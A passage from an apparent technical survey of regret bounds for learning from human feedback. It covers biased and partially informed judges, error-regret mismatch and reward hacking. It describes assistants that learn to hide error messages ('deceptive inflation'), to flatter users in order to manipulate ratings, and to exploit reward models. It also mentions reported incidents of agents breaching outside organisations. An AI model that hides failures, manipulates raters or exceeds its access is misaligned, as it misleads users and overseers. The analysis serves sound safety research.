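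Even a poor opponent helps the learner improve by a constant amount, so after about H stages the opponent is good enough for the conversion. The total is of order dH⁷/ε² comparisons, again multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of candidate reward functions. With d = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 billion comparisons before the extra factor.

A polynomial is smaller than an exponential for large enough ranges, but H⁷ stays above exp(2H) until H is about 6.6, and above exp(H) until H is about 21.5. The theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in d features of the pair, whereas the bandit proof assumes this of rewards.

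The experiments used a reward model in place of human judges. After three rounds of training, a model with 8 billion parameters trained with SE-POPO won 40.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following that adjusts for answer length. The model trained with XPO, which also explores actively, won 38.2%, and the one trained with ordinary iterative DPO won 36.1%. On new prompts like those used in training, the win rates were closer, at 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% respectively.

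A separate test supported the explanation about weak opponents. After three rounds of DPO, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one always came from the starting model.

### Exponential delays

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that some exponential delays actually occur, so a better proof can't rule them out. One of its examples has three responses, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy and favours reward estimates that make this policy look better than a fixed baseline.

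Suppose the baseline usually gives the good response, but VPO hasn't tried it. VPO can make its own policy look best by treating the untried response as worthless. It then keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other, which gives no evidence that the untried one is better. With probability at least 0.16, VPO loses at least half a unit of regularised reward per round for up to exp(η r_max)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward it allows. For r_max = 1 and η = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

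Li and Yan say that InstructGPT's best penalty coefficients were around 0.01 and 0.02. A coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to η = 50, for which the delay could last more than 10²¹ rounds. InstructGPT did not necessarily have this problem, since its developers used a different algorithm and the example is artificial.

Always comparing against a poor reference policy causes a similar delay, for the reason Chen and colleagues gave. Li and Yan instead compare the current policy with the one from the round before, as Wu and Sun do, and they reward exploration that could improve on the current policy. Their regularised regret grows like

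T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

multiplied by polynomial factors in the reward range and the number of responses. There is also a factor for how badly the reference policy disagrees with people, which matters less as η grows. The exponent is 2/3 at η = 1 and approaches 1/2 as the penalty weakens. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor requires a slower rate in T than √T.

Their theorem covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and the paper's main text reports no experiments. Without a penalty, the regret for A responses is of order (A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max)√T. With 100 responses, a reward range of 10 and a target of 0.1, this gives about 1.7 trillion comparisons before logarithms and constants. So removing the exponential is not enough to make a bound useful at realistic budgets.

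### Exploring where data are missing

The 512-feature method of Zhang and colleagues, DEPO, keeps the exponential factor but tries to exploit favourable data. It gives an extra bonus to pairs whose features past comparisons cover poorly. Its bound on preference regret contains the term

exp(O(S)) √(dT/γ),

where S is the maximum length of the reward weights and γ measures how well new comparisons cover the least explored direction. Without a condition on coverage, the term is exp(O(S)) d√T.

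A larger γ favours the first version, but γ is at most 1/d. Feature differences have length at most 1, and γ is largest when they are spread evenly over the d directions. The term √(dT/γ) is therefore at least d√T, so good coverage can improve the bound by at most logarithmic factors.

DEPO's experiments, which again used a reward model as judge, show small gains. After three rounds, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and POPO scored 40.1%. On easy programming problems, where automatic tests decided which program was better, DEPO solved 62.5% and POPO solved 58.2%. These results suggest that the bonus may be useful, but they don't test the regret bound, because the reward of the best policy is unknown.

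### When the bound exceeds the budget

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, average regret is at most 1. The bound d/√T is above 1 until T reaches d², so before then it would hold even for a learner that always gave the worst response. With d = 1,000 features, the bound is vacuous for the first million judgements.

The formula also gives the largest number of features for which a given budget guarantees an average regret of 0.1. The table overstates these numbers because it leaves out constants, logarithms and κ. The bound also requires fresh comparisons chosen during learning, whereas the datasets in the table are fixed.

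| Dataset | Judgements or pairs | Largest d |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 10 |
| InstructGPT | about 30,000 | 17 |
| Zephyr (AI labels) | about 62,000 | 25 |
| Skywork, human-verified part | under 500,000 | 70 |
| HPSv3 (images) | 1.17 million | 108 |
| Skywork, all pairs used | 26 million | 510 |

An algorithm can do well even when its regret bound is vacuous, because the bound has to hold for every reward function in the class and every sequence of prompts, including ones that no developer will meet. In practice, the reward may depend mostly on a few features, and a pretrained model already gives good answers to many prompts.

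For 512 features and 10,000 judgements, d/√T is about 5, so the formula guarantees nothing. Banerjee and colleagues still found large gains at such budgets. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had an AI judge compare their answers with reference answers. With 10,000 human-labelled pairs, which cost $13,000, two of the three models became more helpful than any version trained on AI-labelled data.

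Training on a small labelling budget can also make a model worse. On a summarisation task, one model won 41% of comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs to return to its starting level, and it reached 53% with 12,000. No worst-case bound would have predicted this pattern, so a developer has to measure performance at the budget actually used.

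If a lower bound is larger than the labelling budget, no algorithm can guarantee the target regret on every problem within that budget. An upper bound larger than the budget doesn't establish this, because the proof may be loose. Sekhari and colleagues showed that guaranteeing an average regret of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, or 10,000 for a target of 0.01.

More features can raise the minimum. Suppose prompts fall into 100 unrelated kinds, each with two possible answers whose rewards differ by 0.1. Identifying the better answer takes about 1,500 comparisons for each kind, or 150,000 in total, because a judgement about one kind gives no information about the others. This calculation doesn't show that a particular chatbot will fail, since its prompts may have much more in common.

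### From a training run to a deployed policy

A regret bound covers all the policies that the learner uses during training, but a developer usually deploys one. The standard way to bridge this gap is online-to-batch conversion, which picks one of the T policies uniformly at random. Its expected shortfall is

(1/T) Σ [V(π*) − V(π_t)] = Regret(T)/T.

Chen and colleagues use this conversion to turn regret into a number of samples, which is why POPO returns a mixture of its policies.

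The guarantee covers a policy chosen uniformly at random from all the rounds, but it doesn't cover the last policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds means that a randomly chosen policy falls short of the best policy by 0.001 in expectation. The last policy could still fall short by 1, because a single terrible policy adds only 1 to the total. Developers who deploy the final checkpoint therefore need a separate argument that the policies improve steadily or that the last one is good.

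How often the developer makes the random choice also matters. In the worst case, 1,000 of the million policies fail on every prompt and the others are perfect. If the system picks a new policy for every response, about one response in a thousand fails. If the developer picks once and keeps that policy, the whole deployment has a one in a thousand chance of failing. The expected loss is the same, but the second risk is easier to reduce by testing the chosen policy before release.

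The conversion also requires that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as those in training, because an average over past prompts may not hold for prompts from a different distribution.

### Certifying rare failures

Once the policy is fixed, people can check a random sample of its responses. If the policy fails with probability p on each response, the chance that n independent checks find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean checks, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Over a billion responses, that allows up to about 100,000 failures.

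No algorithm can conclude from 30,000 passed checks alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less often than once in 10,000 responses. A system that fails at that rate passes all 30,000 about 5% of the time, and its record then looks exactly like that of a system that never fails. Finding one failure raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300.

The number of checks needed rises in proportion to the safety required. The costs below use Liu and colleagues' lowest price and Banerjee and colleagues' estimate. However, checking for a subtle failure could cost far more than stating a preference.

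| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost at $0.10 | Cost at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | $39,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | $3.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | $3.9 billion |

Testing a finished policy still takes far fewer human judgements than relying on the regret formula. If each failure reduces reward by one unit, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.0001 to average regret. With 100 features, guaranteeing an average that low through d/√T would take a trillion judgements, compared with 30,000 checks. The regret bound requires more because it has to account for finding a good policy, while the checks only evaluate one policy.

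Three billion checks by an AI judge at a cent each would cost $30 million, but they would cover only the failures that the judge detects. Human checkers have the same limitation. If they notice only half of all failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000 after 30,000 checks that find no failures.

To do better, a developer needs evidence about where failures can occur. Suppose there is good reason to believe that a system can fail only on requests about medicines, which make up 1% of its use. If 30,000 checks of these requests find no failures, they put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate among them, and 1 in a million on the overall rate. The hundredfold improvement comes entirely from the belief that all other requests are safe, which the checks do not test.

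## When the human's judgement is wrong or incomplete

The proofs so far bound regret on the reward that explains people's judgements. In the bandit proof, the true weights θ* are whatever weights generate people's answers. If people make consistent mistakes, θ* reflects both their values and those mistakes, and the learner meets its regret bound by learning both.

Suppose judges consistently prefer the worse of two outputs on 5% of prompts, and each time the learner gives the worse output, it adds 1 to true regret. A learner whose measured regret is √T learns to give the judges what they prefer, so it ends up giving the worse output on those prompts almost every time. Its true regret is about 0.05T. After a million rounds, measured regret is 1,000 and true regret is about 50,000. After a billion rounds, measured regret is about 32,000 and true regret is about 50 million.

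When the human consistently prefers the worse output on some prompts, more labels only lead the learner to that output sooner. A learner that gave the better output on these prompts would have linear measured regret, so an algorithm with a sublinear bound can't keep giving it.

The example assumes that the features can represent the human's mistakes, perhaps because the overrated outputs all sound confident. If the features can't represent them, no choice of weights fits all the human's answers, and the theorem doesn't apply.

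### Noise, corruption and lasting bias

Random slips are much less harmful than consistent mistakes. If a person gives the opposite of their intended answer with probability q, the gap between the better output's chance of being chosen and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2q. For close calls, the learner then needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at q = 0.1 and 25 times as many at q = 0.4. The better output is still chosen more often, so the learner eventually finds it.

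Between random slips and lasting bias is corruption with a limited total. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* studies M sources of feedback, such as annotators, experts or reward models, which all judge the same pair of outputs in each round. One output comes from the learner and the other from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability p_t*, and source m prefers it with probability p_t^m. The theory assumes that for every source

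Σ |p_t^m − p_t*| ≤ ω, summed over t = 1, …, T.

Regret here means preference regret against the reference policy, calculated from the ideal judge's preferences. It therefore measures true performance, even though the learner sees only the imperfect answers.

If the learner knows how its actions change the environment, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. Here T is the number of rounds, M is the number of judges, and ω is the total deviation of each judge over those rounds. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than the larger of these two terms. Over a million rounds, the first term is 1,000 with one judge and 100 with a hundred judges. If ω is 1,000, adding the other 99 judges only reduces the sum from 2,000 to 1,100. When the learner must also discover how the environment works, the regret has another term of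 order √T, which more judges don't reduce because they all watch the same trajectories.

A small example shows why ω is unavoidable. Suppose there are two actions, and the ideal judge would prefer one of them to the reference output with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.5. The actual judges always answer by coin toss. Over a million rounds, their deviations add up to at most 10,000. The learner has no information about which action is better, so it loses 0.01 in half the rounds on average, or 5,000 in total. More judges would not reduce this loss, because they would also answer by coin toss.

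Sublinear regret therefore requires ω to grow more slowly than T. A lasting bias violates this condition. If the ideal judge would choose the better output with probability 0.73 and the actual judge does so with probability 0.27, each such comparison adds 0.46 to ω. If these comparisons make up 5% of rounds, they add 23,000 over a million rounds, and their contribution keeps growing in proportion to T.

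The total deviation from an ideal judge is a crude measure. A careless judge who reverses 10% of answers at random deviates by 0.046 in every round with a reward gap of 1, even though those answers still favour the better output more often than not. The measure also counts differences in people's values as error, when their disagreement may be legitimate.

A learner that treats every source of labels as ideal can have far more regret than the lower bound. The paper constructs a problem in which an optimistic learner that pools all the labels has regret of order min(ω√T, T). With ω = 32 and a million rounds, this is about 32,000, compared with about 1,000 for an algorithm that allows for imperfect sources.

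In the bandit proof, the extra factor of √T seems to come from enlarging the confidence set to allow for wrong judgements. Wrong judgements that add up to ω can shift the estimated weights by an amount of order ω, as measured by the matrix Σ. The confidence set may then exclude the true weights unless its radius β grows by the same amount, and the regret bound multiplies β by √T. The paper's algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to judgements about pairs on which the learner was very uncertain, where a wrong answer shifts the estimate most.

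The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω to set these weights. A developer could choose √(T/M), which leaves the bound's rate unchanged, but the guarantee fails if ω is actually larger. The developer can't tell from the labels whether it is, because ω measures the distance from an ideal judge whom nobody has observed. The bound also multiplies ω by the number of features. With 100 features and an ω of 10,000, the bound is at least a million, which is uninformative for a run of a million rounds.

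### Judges who see only part of what happened

Human feedback can stay biased because people often can't see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software by running commands and can hide the error messages. The user sees only some of the results, forms a belief about what happened, and compares outputs by their expected reward under that belief. The user otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

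If each course of events always looks the same to the user, unlimited comparisons teach the learner how good each one appears. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 when the user can see the error and −2 when the assistant hides it, because the user then can't fix the problem. Leaving the system untouched is worth 0. A user who sees no message thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is untouched and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value silence at −0.2. Hiding the error therefore looks 0.8 better than showing it, although it is actually 1 worse. If installations fail on 5% of requests, a learner with sublinear measured regret hides almost every error, so its true regret over T requests is about 0.05T.

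What the assistant learns depends on what the user believes. If the user believed that more than half of silences hid a failure, they would consider silence worse than a visible error, and the assistant would learn to show its errors.

Lang and colleagues describe the general problem with two kinds of error. Overestimation is the amount by which a course of events looks better than it is, and underestimation is the amount by which it looks worse. For any policy, on average,

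apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

The policy with the highest apparent value looks at least as good as the truly best policy. If it is actually worse, it must lead the human to overestimate more or underestimate less than the best policy does. Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone. They call the second overjustification, because the system gives up some true value to make a good impression. For example, an assistant might clutter its output with long logs to prove that it did the work.

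A learner could correct for this if it knew what the user believes after each observation. But comparisons reveal only average values under those beliefs. The value of −0.2 for silence fits an untouched system worth 0 and a hidden failure worth −2, but it also fits values of 1 and −11. Unless other observations distinguish these two cases, the learner can't tell how bad a hidden failure is. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is sometimes absent and sometimes large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. In their small experiments, modelling the user's beliefs improved performance.

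They also cite two 2024 studies, by Denison et al. and Wen et al., as detailed experimental evidence that such deceptive behaviour emerges when evaluators see too little or have too little time. One remedy is to show evaluators more of what happened, and proposals such as debate between AI systems are meant to help them understand it.

### Accurate reward models with bad optimal policies

A policy can also be bad when every judgement is right, because people have judged only some of the possible outputs. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a developer fits a reward model to fixed data and then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. The new policy may favour outputs that were rare in the data, where the reward model can be badly wrong without raising its average error much. They use the term "error-regret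 mismatch" for cases where the reward model has low training error but the policy that maximises its reward has high regret.

Suppose a prompt about medicines has three possible responses.

| Response | True reward | Share of data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 1 | 69.9% | 1 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer in an unusual style | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1 |

The learned reward is exactly right on 99.9% of the data, and its average error is only 0.0011. But the policy that maximises it gives the harmful answer every time.

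Fluri and colleagues scale regret so that it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. They set a limit L on regret and a limit ε on the reward model's average error, measured as a fraction of the reward range. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model within the error limit, every policy that is optimal under that model has regret below L.

Their main positive theorem is that any distribution that covers every state and action is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt answered in one step, their general condition becomes

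ε < p_min × L / √2,

where p_min is the share of the rarest response in the data. In the example with L = 0.5, the error must be below about 0.00035. The general condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof can't relax it much. A language model has so many possible responses that the rarest might have a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, and no feasible test could confirm an error that small.

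The negative theorems fix a tolerance ε for the reward model's average error. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the data give the state-action pairs it visits a total probability below ε. A reward model can then overrate everything that policy does and still have an average error within ε. For a chatbot, the policy might be to answer dangerous requests with an emoji in place of every space.

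Adding examples of that style to the data doesn't solve the problem if there are many other harmful styles. With ε = 0.01 and 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one style must make up no more than 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that when there are at least 1/ε harmful policies that don't overlap, every data distribution is unsafe. They also derive an exact test for whether a distribution is safe when there is no regularisation, but it requires knowing the true reward.

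Regularisation makes a rare response harder to exploit. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in a million times, and η = 5 as in the earlier examples of the KL penalty. The penalised optimum gives this response 99% of the time only if its learned reward is about 3.7 higher than that of all the others. But the training data may not prevent the learned reward from being that high by mistake. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, only about two pairs in a million include the rare one, so even a very large error in its reward changes the average error in predicted choices by at most 0.000002.

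Fluri and colleagues prove that the ordinary RLHF pipeline is unsafe in this sense whenever every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give. Their positive theorem for regularised training is also weaker. If the data cover everything, the error is small enough and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, the new policy is better than the reference policy but may still be far from the best policy.

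Limiting the range of the learned reward limits how much more likely a rare response can become. If all learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum at η = 5 raises the probability of a response by a factor of at most exp(5), or about 148. The rare response then appears at most 0.015% of the time, but a thousand equally rare responses could together reach 13%.

All these negative results concern the worst reward model that fits the data, which training may never produce. A network that has learned to reject harmful answers in plain English may well reject them in other styles. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest the mismatch may help explain jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give answers its developers trained it to refuse.

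The online learners in the regret proofs can correct the mismatch. When such a learner overrates a harmful style, it tries that style, a person rejects it, and the next reward model is trained on data that includes the rejection. But someone has to see the harmful answer first. If learning about one style gives no information about the others, the learner may have to try them all, like the digits of the combination lock.

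### Repairing a hand-written reward

A developer can write an approximate reward function and use human judgements to find its mistakes, instead of learning a reward from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. Reward hacking means earning a high score on the written reward in a way its designer didn't want. Each round of the method has four steps.

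1. The learner finds a policy that maximises the current reward.
2. It runs this policy and a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations.
3. People compare trajectories from the two policies.
4. The learner fits a correction to the written reward, using all the comparisons so far.

When the written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the fitting rule discourages changing the reward of either one. When it ranks them wrongly, the rule discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. This suits written rewards whose main fault is giving too much reward to bad behaviour.

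The regret theorem covers a version that sometimes explores more widely. This version compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both could still be optimal and the learner's uncertainty about them is within a factor C of the largest available. Otherwise, it chooses its pair by the rule from the bandit proof. For linear rewards and a known environment, regret is of order Cκd√T. This matches the existing bound for learning from scratch up to the factor C, so starting with a good written reward does not improve the bound.

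The evidence for such a benefit comes from experiments on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Favours low treatment costs over the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Merging onto a highway | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
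| Watering tomatoes | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two corrections, repair scored substantially higher on the true reward than every alternative in three tasks, and it matched RLHF from scratch on the highway task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran the main methods with nine random seeds. In every task except the highway one, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, and no alternative was significantly better once people had started giving feedback.

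In the tomato task, RLHF from scratch produced an error-regret mismatch. After 1,800 comparisons, including many in which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes, the learned reward function rewarded every visit. The resulting policy stayed at a single tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each one.

Repair also has limits. In the insulin task, a new policy trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. In the tomato task, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward function.

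The simulated judge in these experiments knew the true reward and made only the random errors of the Bradley-Terry model. The results therefore apply when the reward function is mistaken but the judge is reliable. A person who couldn't tell watered tomatoes from tomatoes that only looked watered would approve of the sprinkler, and this feedback would not correct the learner's reward function.

The main experiments also used C = 0, which the regret theorem doesn't cover. Another theorem covers this version, but it assumes noiseless judgements based on regret and guarantees only that the policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy.

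Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the regret theorem separately on three random problems with six states, three actions and four steps. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of the run. To get this result, they had to make the confidence set much narrower than the theorem prescribes, because the prescribed set would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

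### When the learner influences the judge

People's standards may also change in response to what the learner shows them. Suppose a user rates an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 1, but becomes suspicious after a flattering answer and rates the next answer 0.5 lower, whatever it is. An assistant that is always honest earns 0.8 per round, while one that always flatters earns 0.5 per round after the first.

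Ordinary regret is lower for the flatterer than for the honest assistant because it doesn't account for how the user would have reacted to a different history. After an honest answer, flattery would have earned 1, so the honest assistant's regret grows by 0.2 per round and reaches 200,000 after a million rounds. The flatterer has no regret because an honest answer after flattery would have earned only 0.3.

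Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to deal with this problem. Write r_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the reward in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t. Against the best single action y, policy regret is

max over y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) − Σ r_t(x_1, …, x_t).

Policy regret compares the learner's rewards with those that would have followed if it had taken action y from the start. The honest assistant's policy regret is zero, and the flatterer's is about 300,000 after a million rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. The honest assistant is a counterexample because its ordinary regret is linear.

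Policy regret causes a different problem when the rewards are human ratings, because manipulation that raises ratings counts as good performance. Suppose that flattery makes the user less critical, so that every later answer gets the maximum rating of 1. An assistant that always flatters then earns the highest ratings, and one that stays honest has linear policy regret. If the rewards measured the user's real interests, policy regret would include the damage done by flattery.

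Paul Christiano's 2015 Arbital essay *Online guarantees and AI control* draws a related distinction. Online guarantees are regret bounds that hold for any sequence of inputs. In the essay, an agent chooses an action and then receives a function that assigns a payoff to every action it could have taken. A person might supply this function after seeing what the agent did, so the action may have influenced the payoffs.

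If a guarantee holds the payoff function fixed, the agent predicts the function and picks the action with the highest payoff. If the guarantee lets the function depend on the action, the agent predicts how people would judge after each possible action and takes this into account. Christiano writes that guarantees with fixed payoffs are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for controlling AI. A likely reason is that an agent with fixed payoffs gains nothing by changing how people judge. It may still change their judgement by accident, and the guarantee doesn't cover any harm that results. Christiano's distinction concerns an action's effect on its own payoff, while policy regret also covers its effects on later rounds.

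No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the judge's ratings can depend on everything the learner has done so far. Arora and colleagues prove this with a judge who reacts only to the learner's first action. Suppose an assistant can open with either of two answers, and one of them permanently destroys the user's trust. The user rates everything at 0 after that answer and everything at 1 otherwise. The assistant can't know in advance which answer is bad, so however it chooses, there is a user for whom it picks the bad one with probability at least one half. With that user, its expected policy regret over a million rounds is about 500,000 or more. Its ordinary regret is zero, because in every round all answers would have received the same rating.

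The situation improves if the judge reacts only to the current action and the previous m. Arora and colleagues convert any bandit algorithm with ordinary regret R(T) into one with low policy regret by repeating each action for a block of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. The algorithm then receives the average reward of the block as if it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block can still reflect the judge's reaction to earlier blocks, so policy regret is at most

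τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With R(T) = √T, blocks of 100 rounds and a memory of one round (m = 1), the bound on policy regret is about 20,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. With a memory of ten rounds, it rises to about 110,000. Choosing a block length τ of order T^(1/3) gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), so the average per round still goes to zero. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a user who never comes back after one bad answer.

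## Mistakes that cannot be undone

When a user leaves for good after one bad answer, the learner is in a trap, a state from which it can never regain the lost reward. Its regret then grows linearly whatever it does next. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps through the best average reward still available in the very long run. An action avoids traps if it keeps that average as high as possible. By this definition, many permanent changes are harmless. A robot that breaks a cup can't undo the damage, but if the house has plenty of cups, the robot can go on earning as much reward as before.

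### Heaven or Hell

The simplest problem that contains a trap has two actions that the learner has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the other to a reward of 0, and the learner has no evidence about which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The assistant whose first answer might destroy the user's trust faced the same problem. The learner has no evidence yet about which world it is in, so it picks left with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T if left leads to Heaven and pT if left leads to Hell. These add up to T, so regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the two worlds.

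A safe alternative doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner can also wait, which pays 0.5 per round, and one untried action leads either to Heaven or to Hell. A learner that first tries this action in round t loses 0.5 in each of the t − 1 earlier rounds if the action leads to Heaven, or 0.5 in each of the T − t + 1 remaining rounds if it leads to Hell. The two regrets add up to T/2 for every t, and also if the learner waits forever. Waiting provides no information, so it only moves the loss from one case to the other.

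An optimistic learner like the one in the √T proof would try the unknown action in the first round because, as far as it knows, the action could lead to Heaven. Regret theorems for such learners therefore need an assumption that rules out this problem.

### Starting again after each episode

Regret analyses usually assume that the learner returns to its starting state after every episode of H steps. If episodes last ten steps, a learner that chooses Hell loses at most 10 in reward, and in the next episode it knows which action to avoid. The bounds of Wu and Sun and of Kausik and colleagues for trajectory comparisons depend on this assumption.

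A reset may restore the learner's surroundings without undoing what it did. A chatbot starts each new conversation with an empty screen, but a user who took a dangerous dose on its advice in the last one is still ill. Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations, and OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had likely attacked the company Hugging Face. Whether an episode fully resets is therefore an empirical question about the system the agent runs in.

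Even when resets work, the bound allows serious failures, and a learner that explores tends to fail early, when it has the least data. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing an episode intact and 0 for destroying itself, and the laboratory replaces each destroyed robot. A regret of √T allows the learner to destroy 100 robots in the first 10,000 episodes. Kosoy points out that such theorems allow many fatal mistakes during training. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a spacecraft or for surgery if no simulation is accurate enough to train in.

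Giving accidents a larger penalty doesn't reduce the number of accidents that a bound of this type allows. If one accident is as bad as losing the reward from a million rounds of ordinary work, rewards span a range a million times wider, and the bound grows by the same factor. Some safety arguments therefore use regret bounds only in low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't matter much.

### Environments with a way back

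Without resets, a theorem can assume that the learner can always return to earlier states. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures how hard this is by the diameter D, which is the largest average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, over all pairs of states. An environment with a finite diameter is called communicating, and it contains no traps.

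Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic about both rewards and transitions. With S states and A actions, its regret over T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 D S √(A T log(T/δ)).

The diameter D appears in the bound because a bad action can take the learner to a part of the environment from which returning takes up to D steps. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T only after about 12 billion steps. If D is a hundred times larger, the learner needs about 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same average regret.

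A better proof could not remove the diameter D from the regret bound, because Jaksch and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided the run is long enough. More recent theory still assumes that the diameter is finite. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies regret that grows like log T, and its simple upper bound on the best possible constant in front of log T contains D³.

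A finite diameter may also be too large for the bound to be useful. If recovery takes ten million steps and the run lasts one million, the learner is stuck for the rest of the run even though the environment is communicating. A developer who relies on such a bound needs evidence that recovery is both possible and quick.

### Judging the learner from where it stands

Another way to obtain a theorem is to compare the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. Kosoy describes a version of episodic regret that does this without any real reset. In each episode, the comparator starts from the state that the learner's earlier actions led to and acts optimally from there, so if the learner entered a trap in an earlier episode, the comparator starts in the trap too.

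Jaksch and colleagues mention the extreme case of a learner that always takes the highest immediate reward. If regret along the learner's own path counts only immediate rewards, this learner has zero regret, even if it never moves to a state where much higher rewards are available.

Asymptotic optimality, a standard that Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2011, has the same feature. Write h_t for everything that has happened before round t, V*(h_t) for the best expected future reward from that point, and V^π(h_t) for what the learner's policy π will earn. Values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

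V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0

in every environment that a computer could simulate. In the weak version, only the average of this difference has to go to zero.

In Hell, every action earns 0, so V* and V^π are both 0 and the learner meets the standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally".

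The standard can even favour the reckless learner over the careful one. The table shows this for the problem with a waiting option, when future rewards are discounted only slightly.

| Learner | If the action leads to Heaven | If the action leads to Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the action at once | Optimal, earns 1 per round | Optimal, earns 0 per round |
| Always waits | Not optimal, earns 0.5 per round | Optimal, earns 0.5 per round |

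Only the learner that tries the action is asymptotically optimal in both worlds, although in one of them it earns nothing forever.

### Why such a learner tries everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that this recklessness is unavoidable for a learner that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, assuming that the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever. Under this "No Heaven" assumption, any event that stays within the learner's reach will eventually happen, with probability 1. The learner therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

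In the proof, a learner tries some course of action n times and then stops for good. Some computable environment matches everything the learner has seen, but in that environment one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. The learner would never find this out, so it would permanently fall short of the optimum there. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt.

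If each attempt at something dangerous destroys the learner with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

This theorem applies only to learners that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and it doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out some environments, but then the guarantee no longer covers those environments.

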